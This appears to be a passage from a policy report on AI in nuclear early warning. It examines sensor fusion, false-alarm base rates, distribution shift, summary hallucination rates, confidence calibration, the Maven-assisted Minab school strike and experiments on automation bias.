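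Requiring two sensors to agree also means missing more real attacks. If the radar detects 99% of them, and its misses are unrelated to the classifier's, both will detect about 98%.

The least certain number in the example is the 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats such a probability as a degree of belief, and the first of the method's main problems it discusses is the evidence available for estimating the probabilities. The estimate should also change with events. If a crisis raised the yearly chance to 1 in 10, an alarm from the original classifier alone would be real about 9% of the time. Software can interpret the same sensor data differently in a crisis only if somebody supplies an estimate of the danger, which may be wrong.

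An officer could easily misread the classifier's score for the same reason. A classifier trained on one missile for every 10,000 harmless events could be right 99.99% of the time by calling everything harmless, so developers often train it on a much higher share of missiles than it would meet in use. If they used equal numbers of missiles and harmless events, a score of 0.99 would mean odds of 99 to 1 that an event in that mixture was a missile. In the example above, with one attack for every ten million harmless events, the chance that an event with the same score is an attack would be about 1 in 100,000.

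An alarm with a 9% chance of being real would still justify waking senior officers and checking every other source, because that chance is far higher than the chance of an attack on an ordinary day. But ten out of eleven such alarms would be false, and no sane policy would allow a launch on that basis.

### How one model can undo two sensors

Two sensors give independent evidence only if no single cause can make both wrong. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) cautions that warning messages may not be entirely independent unless people fully understand the sources of uncertainty, and that a systematic error can affect all of them. Software can introduce such an error even when the sensors work correctly.

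Suppose developers train one model on satellite and radar data together. In the training data, a faint radar echo is nearly always a missile when the satellites have already detected a plume, so the model gives faint echoes more weight whenever the satellites detect one. Then the satellites register sunlight reflecting off a cloud as a plume. The model treats ordinary radar noise as the missile's echo and returns a high score. It has counted the satellite error twice, and an officer who receives only the score cannot tell that the radar data alone would not have indicated a missile.

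Colonel Stevie Medeiros, another FORGE manager, told Sodders that the older data often sat in separate systems and that FORGE will process all of it centrally. FORGE will eventually take in data from the early-warning radars too. Central processing can preserve dual phenomenology and make the comparison faster if FORGE assesses each type of sensor's data separately and then compares the results. Merging the raw measurements into one score would make the safeguard much weaker, even with both sensors still working. It is unclear from the public descriptions which approach the Space Force has chosen for strategic warning.

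Richter and Tom see the same danger in China, where military-affiliated researchers have used machine learning to merge measurements from several sensors into a single identification of a missile. They judge that China probably doesn't require dual phenomenology, but acknowledge that secrecy prevents high confidence and that merging data doesn't prove the requirement is absent.

Engineers keep proposing to merge sensor data because it can reduce noise, keep the system working when one sensor fails, and detect an attack whose signal in each sensor is too weak for either to report alone. A warning centre that requires separate detections from each sensor will miss some of these attacks. It could reasonably use separate detections to decide whether there is a missile, and merged data to follow the missile once both sensors have reported it. Richter and Tom treat separate algorithms for each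 type of sensor as one sign that a country takes dual phenomenology seriously.

Separate algorithms can also make the same mistakes if they share training data or suppliers. If two teams train their models on the same simulated missiles, both models will learn the simulation's mistakes. GAO found that several contractors in the first two operational batches of low-orbit satellites use the same supplier for their infrared sensors and clutter software. GAO describes this as an advantage because lessons from the demonstration satellites will carry over. But a flaw in that supplier's software could also produce the same false track on satellites from different manufacturers, and a crew might mistake that single error for independent confirmation from several satellites.

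New kinds of sensor would help more than additional satellites of the same kind. In February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for cheap missile-tracking sensors that they could build at a rate of 100 or more a year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*, the unit was interested in optical, radio and laser instruments. The request was for missile defence, but such sensors could also provide independent checks on a warning, as long as nobody merges their data before comparing it.

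### Learning without an attack to learn from

Test launches and simulations have to stand in for data from a real attack, and Falcone and colleagues explain why simulations are a weak substitute. A simulated missile is only as accurate as the intelligence about the real one. If analysts have the plume's brightness wrong, the classifier learns the wrong brightness, and there may be too few real events to expose the mistake. A classifier can also learn quirks of the simulator, such as overly regular noise, and do well in tests for reasons that would not apply in a real attack.

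Synthetic images are a normal way to make up for scarce data. The software company ThermoAnalytics promotes them in *OPIR Surveillance* (2026) for training satellite software to recognise objects on the ground. Developers can usually test that software on real trucks and buildings, but they have no real examples of a mass launch, with hundreds of plumes at once, overlapping tracks and perhaps nuclear explosions blinding some of the sensors.

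The resulting weakness is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The clearest case is a new missile. Falcone and colleagues suggest that a classifier fitted too closely to Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre in flight, are dimmer and faster than the missiles that older methods were designed to track. Unusual lighting is another case, and in 1983 reflected sunlight caused a serious false alarm. A change of sensor can also cause a shift, since a classifier trained on images from high orbit has not been trained on the moving background seen from low orbit.

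These shifts can make the classifier discard an unfamiliar missile as a false track or report an unfamiliar reflection as a missile. In either case, it still returns a score, which may not show that the input was unusual. An adversary could also create such inputs on purpose. No public study seems to have measured how far a missile classifier's accuracy falls with a new weapon or unusual light, so the size of the problem is unknown outside classified programmes.

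Stengel said Northrop would keep retraining the model, adding new weapons to the training scenarios as other countries introduced them. This works for a missile that satellites have recorded often enough or that intelligence agencies have described accurately, but not for one that a rival keeps hidden until it is used. Retraining can also change how the model handles older missiles, so developers have to test it on those again each time.

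Supporters of these tools reply that a classifier has to learn what rockets, fires, reflections and falling debris look like, not what a nuclear war looks like, and that there are plenty of examples of all four. American satellites have watched for launches since 1970, and Albon notes that they also detected missiles fired in combat during the 1991 Gulf War. With about 1,200 false tracks for each real launch, developers have more examples of harmless events than they could easily use.

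Work on wildfires supports this view. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes fire detectors of under a megabyte, small enough to run on a satellite. Fires fill only a tiny fraction of the pixels in satellite images. A model first learned the ordinary patterns of the Earth's surface by filling in hidden parts of images. It was then adjusted to find fires and tested on data in which fires were as rare as in the full set of images. A missile-warning programme could use the same method to learn from decades of unlabelled, uneventful images. A mistake about a missile would be much more serious than one about a fire, though, so this is evidence that the approach can work but gives little indication of the error rates a warning centre would get.

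The reply is convincing for individual rockets of familiar types, and it weakens the fear that software would miss a large attack by bad luck. If a classifier caught each missile 99% of the time, and its misses were unrelated, the chance of missing every missile in an attack of just five would be 1 in 10 billion. A missed attack would almost certainly have a common cause, such as a new missile with a plume that the classifier discards every time. A large archive of ordinary launches does little to solve this problem, which is a form of distribution shift.

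The reply also covers only whether an object is a missile. A perfect classifier would still report every launch in a submarine exercise like the Soviet one of March 1980, because those missiles are real.

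## Combining and summarising many sources

A warning crew needs information that missile sensors don't record to recognise that a real launch is part of an exercise. For example, a navy may have told ships to stay out of an area, or an analyst may have seen the same submarines rehearse a week earlier. Governments receive this information as notices, intercepted messages, photographs and written reports, most of which never reach the warning crew. Software could read all of them, but its summary could leave out the one detail that would show an alarm was false.

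### What the Pentagon has asked for

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, published a software request titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It describes a program that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geographic data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. New data must appear on the screen or be available to a query within five seconds of arriving, and DIU would prefer two.

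People would see the results on displays, and other machines would receive them directly to drive automated command-and-control software. Each alert would carry a confidence score. The alerts would have to work whether an analyst approves each one, a person only supervises, or the process is fully automatic.

The request doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, links it to missile defence, where operators with few interceptors must quickly decide where to use them. The time limits fit that job better than nuclear warning. In Blair's timeline, crews have about three minutes after the first detection to report whether North America is under threat, so getting the picture three seconds sooner saves less than 2% of that time. The request is still relevant to nuclear warning because many of the same satellites and radars serve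 both missions.

DIU expects the engine to ordinarily receive 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, roughly the same as one high-definition video stream. Other software must therefore discard most of the sensor data before it reaches the engine. Bursts could reach about 5 gigabytes a minute, some 200 times the ordinary rate, and would probably come in a crisis, when people have the least time to notice that something has gone wrong.

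### From many reports to one picture

Suppose a country fires a missile from a submarine in a test it announced to shipping the day before. A satellite detects the plume and, some minutes later, a radar picks up the missile. The shipping notice is in a maritime database. An intelligence report from last month describes the submarine's crew training for war. Good software would connect these four pieces of information and tell the warning crew that this is probably the announced test.

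An AI system that combines sources first has to convert each one into a form it can use. A shipping notice, for example, may be a scanned page in another language. Secrecy rules or an incompatible format may keep a source out altogether, and nothing on the screen will show that it is missing.

The program then aligns the reports in time and place. A long-range missile travels at about 7 kilometres a second, so two sensors whose clocks differ by two seconds will place it 14 kilometres apart. Written reports are harder to align because they carry several dates. An analyst may file a report today about a photograph taken last week of building work that began last year. A program that uses the filing date will treat the building work as new.

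The program must next work out which reports describe the same object. There are 120 ways to pair five satellite tracks one-to-one with five radar tracks, and more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten with ten. Programs avoid trying every combination by scoring how well positions and speeds agree. A simple program keeps only the best overall match, even if another fitted almost as well. Splitting one object into two makes a single test missile look like a pair, and merging two objects leaves one missile uncounted. DIU acknowledges that existing tools struggle with closely spaced objects.

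A program that combines written reports risks counting one source twice. Suppose a report of unusual activity at a naval base is four times as likely when an attack is coming as when it isn't. Two such reports from separate observers would multiply the odds of an attack by 16. But if the second report only repeated the first, the odds should rise fourfold, and a program that missed the repetition would overstate them by a factor of four. Sensors that share an error cause the same problem.

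Ranking determines what a busy person sees first, and often what they see at all. Developers have to tell the program what counts as important, and the natural choice is signs of a threat, such as a new missile or a unit leaving its barracks. But the facts that end false alarms tend to be dull. A shipping notice that explains a launch is a routine form among thousands, and a program trained on what analysts chose to open in the past might well put it near the bottom. Developers could counter this by making the program search for innocent explanations after every launch and report the result, even when it finds none.

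### What summaries leave out and make up

A summary has to drop something, and expressions of doubt are easy to drop. "One source of uncertain reliability believes the submarine may be carrying live warheads" can become "the submarine is carrying live warheads" in a summary.

Some of the clearest measurements of such errors come from medicine and science, where experts can compare a summary with its source. In *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check notes that a language model wrote from transcripts of consultations. The model invented 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and the omission rate was 3.45%. The clinicians judged that 44% of the inventions could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

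Rates this low can still add up. If each sentence in a 20-sentence briefing independently had a 1.47% chance of being invented, about one briefing in four would contain an invented sentence. Errors probably cluster in the harder briefings, so fewer briefings would be affected, but the hard ones would contain more errors.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the original texts did, even when prompted for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

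Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, and the error rates have probably fallen. But the material was easier than intelligence reporting. Each summary covered one consultation or one piece of research, and nobody had written the source to deceive. A warning summary might draw on hundreds of reports that contradict one another. Neither study measured how often a model drops the one item that changes the meaning of all the others, which would be the most useful measurement for a warning centre.

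Readers can catch an invented detail more easily than an omission. An officer who doubts a statement can ask for the report behind it, and DIU requires data provenance, a record of where each item came from. But that record doesn't help an officer who doesn't know that a shipping notice was left out. DIU also requires "transparent reasoning", which is harder to make useful. A language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it arrived at its answer, and someone has to find time to read it during a three-minute assessment.

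### Whether a confidence score can be checked

The last step is to attach a confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the program is right. Of 100 alerts scored at 90%, about 90 should be correct, though chance would usually put the number between 84 and 96. If only 70 were correct, the program would be overconfident, and developers would have to rescale its scores.

This check requires many alerts whose true cause later became known, which exist for some questions. Crews soon find out whether a bright spot was a rocket and roughly where it came down, and other countries launch often enough to provide many scores and outcomes to compare. But no launch has ever been the start of a nuclear attack, so there are no real attacks to compare with the scores for that question.

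A record of only false alarms is a poor test of a program's score for how likely an alarm is to be a real attack. Suppose a program gave each of ten past alarms a 10% chance of being an attack. If that score was right, there was still a 35% chance that all ten would be false. If the right score was 1%, the chance was 90%. Ten false alarms would be unsurprising in either case, so they can't show which score to believe. Developers can test the scores on simulated attacks, but the scores will then be calibrated to the simulation, including the number of attacks its designers put in.

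DIU requires confidence scores but sets no test of their calibration. Vendors must supply documentation that lets the government evaluate their models and test data. A demonstrated ability to validate a model on realistic operational cases is only a "differentiator", a feature that helps a bid stand out.

A warning centre could avoid part of the problem by having the program give separate scores on whether an object is a missile, where it is heading and whether it matches an announced test, rather than the chance of an attack. Crews can compare these scores with ordinary launches. Commanders would still have to judge the chance of an attack, which nobody can check, but they wouldn't mistake that judgement for a measurement.

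### Maven and the school in Minab

The best field evidence on this kind of software comes from conventional war, where the US military's main system is Maven, made by the data company Palantir. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes Maven as a response to information overload. Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons, and uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on interviews with officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry.

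In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven cut much of the staff work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Arab News reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. None of these figures measures how many of the targets were correct.

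One of the targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, which two Tomahawk missiles hit on 28 February. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and that the Minab prosecutor counted 156. Iranian officials put the toll at more than 150, including around 120 schoolchildren, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (AsiaOne, 2026). Counts published in March were higher. Military Times reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) reported at least 175.

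The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

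Other accounts of the error are hard to reconcile. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, although the 2018 commercial image is older than that. AsiaOne reported that the UN mission found the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site.

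AI's part in the Minab school strike is not established. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information. By their account, the mistake was in the database before Maven received it, and nobody caught it afterwards. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He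 Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. He may well be right, but a person can base the final call on a machine's recommendation.

Minab also supports the argument for combining more sources. The fact that could have saved the school had been in an American government computer for more than six years. Software could have flagged the contradiction by comparing the analyst's note with the main database, and current AI seems capable of that task. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions have already caught some anomalies. But before the strike, the system's 150 inputs did not include the one with this fact, and the large number of inputs may have led staff to assume that the system checked everything.

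### From target lists to missile warnings

Some of what went wrong in Iran is less likely in nuclear warning. Maven's users chose fixed sites from stored intelligence, some of it years old, whereas a warning crew judges what sensors detected seconds or minutes ago. Maven's users also had a thousand targets in a day and could give little attention to each, while every senior officer on the call would focus fully on a suspected nuclear attack.

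Warning crews are worse off in two respects, though. Washington chose when to attack Iran and could have spent longer on its target list, but a warning crew can't delay an incoming missile. Commanders in a conventional campaign can also use photographs of what they hit to measure how often the software's recommendations were right. Warning crews have no comparable record of real attacks to learn from.

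An out-of-date database could cause errors in both settings. Analysts keep records of which bases hold nuclear missiles and which hold conventional ones. Suppose a country converted a nuclear base to conventional missiles and nobody updated the record. A program that combined a launch from that base with the old entry would report a nuclear launch. Satellites and radars would both confirm the launch, but neither could correct the entry, so the usual practice of requiring two kinds of sensor would not catch the error.

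Crews could also misunderstand what the software does. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. In a warning centre, an officer might believe that the program checks every launch against all announced tests when it uses only the tests listed in one database. That officer would read "no matching test" as evidence of an attack.

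The Pentagon had meanwhile cut its civilian-harm prevention teams by roughly 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school. Nothing suggests that the Pentagon made these cuts because it had Maven. Still, a warning centre that buys software to combine its sources could easily decide it needs fewer officers to telephone radar sites, and those calls are one of the few checks that don't depend on the software.

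### When more information feeds a crisis

For most of the nuclear age, officials saw better situational awareness as a benefit with few drawbacks. They expected clearer and earlier warning to reduce miscalculation and give leaders more time. Hersman, Younis and colleagues challenge this view in *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, published in 2020 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They argue that the technology for gathering and combining information can itself feed escalation. They warn that rivals may mistake surveillance for preparation to attack or lose track of whether a threat is conventional or nuclear. The rest of their argument concerns the leaders who receive the information.

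They call this second problem information complexity, meaning that decision-makers can't find, manage and interpret what they need. It can lead to paralysis, in which leaders fail to decide in time, and Hersman and colleagues point out that in a crisis, not deciding is itself a decision. It can also bias decisions, because people with too much to absorb fall back on what they already believe or give too much weight to whatever they heard first.

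Most of the supporting evidence comes from experiments that did not involve nuclear command. In one, giving participants more relevant information during simulated command-and-control tasks did not improve their performance, and they reported a poorer grasp of the situation and less trust in their teammates. Other studies the CSIS team cites found that overloaded people discard complex or conflicting information and settle for worse answers to save time. These results make the effect plausible in a nuclear crisis, but they don't show how large it would be.

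A historical example dates from 1956, when the Hungarian Revolution and the Suez Crisis overlapped. A Soviet fleet was passing through the Dardanelles on exercise, a British jet crashed in Syria, and radar operators wrongly reported Soviet troop movements. These events were unrelated, but together they gave the impression that the Soviet Union was about to intervene in Egypt.

People made that connection without any software. But DIU wants its engine to "uncover hidden patterns", and the number of possible false patterns grows much faster than the amount of data. A hundred events form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand events form 499,500. If one unrelated pair in every thousand looked connected by chance, the program would find about five false connections among the hundred events and about 500 among the thousand. Developers can require stronger evidence for each connection as the data grows, but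 the program will then miss some real ones. A crisis makes this harder, because rival forces really are moving in response to the same events, so many of the connections will be real but harmless.

Supporters of fusion software can argue that it relieves overload, because a commander sees one picture instead of 150 feeds. This is a good answer to the worry about paralysis, but the software does less to reduce bias and may make it worse, because a single picture can hide disagreements between sources that would make a commander think again. In 1979 and 1980, American officers recognised false alarms partly because one source contradicted another. A display that listed a satellite detection, no radar track yet and a missile test due that morning would take longer to read than a score of 85%, but it would show the contradiction.

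Hersman and colleagues worry equally about sceptics who reject good information because they distrust the system that produced it. They recommend that leaders get to know the technology well before a crisis, not that leaders know less. They also cite experiments in which interactive training games reduced six cognitive biases by more than 30% immediately and by more than 20% up to three months later. The players had feedback and repeated practice, which a president handling a first nuclear alarm would lack without exercises arranged beforehand.

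## How operators and leaders use a machine's answer

Official pledges keep a person between the software and a nuclear launch. That person is a useful check only if they don't repeat the software's mistakes. Suppose the software raises one false alarm a year. An officer who compares each alarm with other sources and recognises nine in ten as false would let one through every ten years. An officer who mostly reads the software's own summary might recognise two in ten, and would let one through about every fifteen months. Either officer would count as a human in the loop, meaning a person who must act before the software's output takes effect.

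Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. An officer who reports an attack because the display shows one, although the radar sites have detected nothing, makes a commission error. A crew makes an omission error if it misses a problem, such as a failing sensor or a real missile, because the software didn't point it out. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when the machine performs better than people. A commander could prolong a false alarm by refusing to believe software that correctly matched a launch to an announced test, or could disbelieve a correct warning.

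### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed a response. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

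The aid missed six of the session's 100 events. Students who had the aid responded correctly to 65% of those six, compared with 97% for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. On average, students followed almost four of them, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The aid still improved overall results. Students who had it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 for those without it. That average could mislead a military deciding whether to adopt the aid, because most events in a warning centre are routine launches, and one wrong response to a serious false alarm could outweigh years of slightly better routine work. The aid also didn't make the task feel easier, which is weak evidence that such software may not relieve overloaded crews.

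Afterwards, the students estimated on average that the aid had caught 81% of events, when it had caught 94%. They underrated it and still followed it against better evidence, so an officer's assurance that he or she would never blindly trust a computer is weak evidence of what that officer would do.

In a second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Having a partner made no measurable difference to either kind of error, and Skitka reports that a parallel study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews. Nuclear forces use two-person rules mainly to stop anyone from acting alone, and two officers reading the same display could easily make the same mistake.

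### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries engaged 11 targets, two of which were friendly aircraft, and three aircrew died. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist, draws on more than 35 years of work on the system in *Patriot Wars*. Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, which the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space in a nuclear war, but Patriot operates in lower, more crowded skies, where misidentification is much more likely.

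In one incident, the software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and a battery shot it down. Commanders then had the batteries put their launchers on standby, apparently so that someone could check the target before the next shot. Later, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the change allowed one to fire, and its interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18.

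Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that people had final authority over firing in both incidents. In the F/A-18 case that authority did little good, because the officer who gave the order either didn't know or had forgotten what it would make the machine do. Commanders had added the standby step as a human check after the first shootdown, but it failed the first time it was needed.

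The crews had mostly done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but the crews' training, which was largely rote drills, did not cover this. In a 1992 working paper, Hawley had warned about relying on the automatic mode.

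Calling this automation bias risks putting too much of the blame on the operators. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that choices about software development by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the shootdowns. Hawley's 2007 account is compatible with this, since it traces the operators' failings to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. In a nuclear warning centre, an officer's ability to question the software would likewise depend largely on what others had taught them about its faults.

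### Nine thousand people and 236 cadets

Few experiments have tested how people use AI advice on a military task. The largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice.

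How often people switched after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least background switched about 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Newly trained warning crews might well be in that middle group.

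The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, but not how often that reliance was a mistake, because switching was sometimes the right choice. The high-knowledge end also has little data, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the survey group. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for differences such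 as practice scores.

Cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the matched public sample. This is decent evidence that the cadets' trust was closer than the public's to what the adviser deserved.

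The finding on algorithm aversion is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But they counted everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. They write that they included only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their counts suggest that they also included advice that agreed with it. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions provided AI advice, so cadets would have received advice in about 524 of these rounds, and the analysis includes 516.

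The published figure probably includes many cadets who had already given the right answer, saw the AI agree, and had no reason to switch. Otherwise, since the advice was right in about half the rounds, the figure would mean that cadets rejected roughly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from cadets' confidence in their own answers.

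Other differences might explain part of the cadets' advantage. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did received a small course credit. Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training probably helped, but the experiment can't show that. The experiment also didn't test omission errors.

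Real cases of algorithm aversion are hard to identify too. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. But an article from the Stanley Center says Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted it too much. Whether the crew trusted Aegis too little or too much depends on how it identified the aircraft, and the two accounts contradict each other on that.

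### A simulated nuclear crisis

The experiment closest to nuclear warning is a small one described in *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's Effective Altruism Forum post summarizing an undergraduate thesis. In it, 113 people faced five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, participants had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

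Some participants also saw a risk assessment written by Tao, which they believed came from an AI trained on military data. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI make an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis.

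These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean that 11, 3 and 4 people launched. The main difference comes from about eight people responding to one scenario. Most participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. Tao didn't test advice from a human expert, so participants may have been deferring to any confident adviser, not to machines in particular.

The design also made deferring to the AI a clear mistake, because the AI used the same 25 indicators as the participants. In a warning centre, software might use thousands of inputs that the officer has never seen. A score that conflicts with the officer's own display could be an error or reflect something the officer doesn't know, so deferring would sometimes be reasonable. The officer needs a way to tell which it is in the time available.

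### From a survey to a live alarm

Nobody in these experiments faced real consequences, and it is unclear which way that biases the results. Tao expects people to be more vigilant when the stakes are high, and senior decision-makers may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But stress, time pressure and complexity tend to make automation bias worse. The percentages therefore can't be assumed to hold in a warning centre. The finding that people rely too much on machines is more credible, because students, pilots and Patriot crews have all acted on a machine's wrong output when better information was available.

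Cadets also differ greatly from the people who would judge a nuclear alarm. Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that officers questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power. Their scepticism may be a good sign, but these surveys record only what officers say about trust, and Skitka's students followed their aid despite having doubts about it.

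No experiment has tested how a head of state uses a machine's answer, and a president might never see the software's output directly. In the American procedure, an officer reports a level of confidence to the president. If that officer has deferred to the software, the president hears the software's judgement as the officer's own and may have no reason to question it.

Leaders may also trust a machine selectively. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI-generated inputs. Participants embraced the AI when it supported their existing views and dismissed it when it didn't. A workshop can't measure how common this is. If leaders behave the same way, one who already fears an attack would accept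 a false alarm and reject a correct all-clear.

The experiments differ most from a warning centre in how often the machine fails. Skitka's students faced 12 failures in about 67 minutes and still followed most of the wrong instructions. A warning officer might face one serious false alarm in a career. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiments may therefore understate automation bias with a very reliable system.

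### Boredom and lost skill

After the Patriot shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time when 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom might come before "one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very poor at watching a machine for long periods in case it fails, and that it is unrealistic to expect them to do so reliably.

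People tend to check software less carefully as it becomes more accurate, partly because they find fewer mistakes. If software makes one mistake in 20 results, an officer who checks 20 results a shift will find about one mistake per shift. If it makes one in 10,000, the officer will find one about every 500 shifts, which is more than two years' work. Few people would keep checking carefully for that long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

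A very unreliable system also weakens the human check. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes a radiotherapy machine that often stopped with poorly explained error messages. Operators got into the habit of pressing a key to continue, dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. A crew that dismisses hundreds of false missile tracks could form the same habit, which is a good reason to filter them out. But filtering also makes crews more likely to believe the remaining alarms, including the false ones.

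Automation can also take away the practice that makes human oversight useful. In 1979 and 1980, American command posts held nearly seven routine calls a day to discuss harmless detections. If software resolved 99% of those cases, crews would hold about one such call every two weeks. They would lose most of their practice in questioning sensor sites and identifying strange tracks, skills they would need when the software failed.

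A study of airline pilots provides some evidence about which skills fade. According to Inside Science, a team led by the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying the level of automation and introducing equipment failures. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Recognising a failed instrument is close to what a warning officer has to do.

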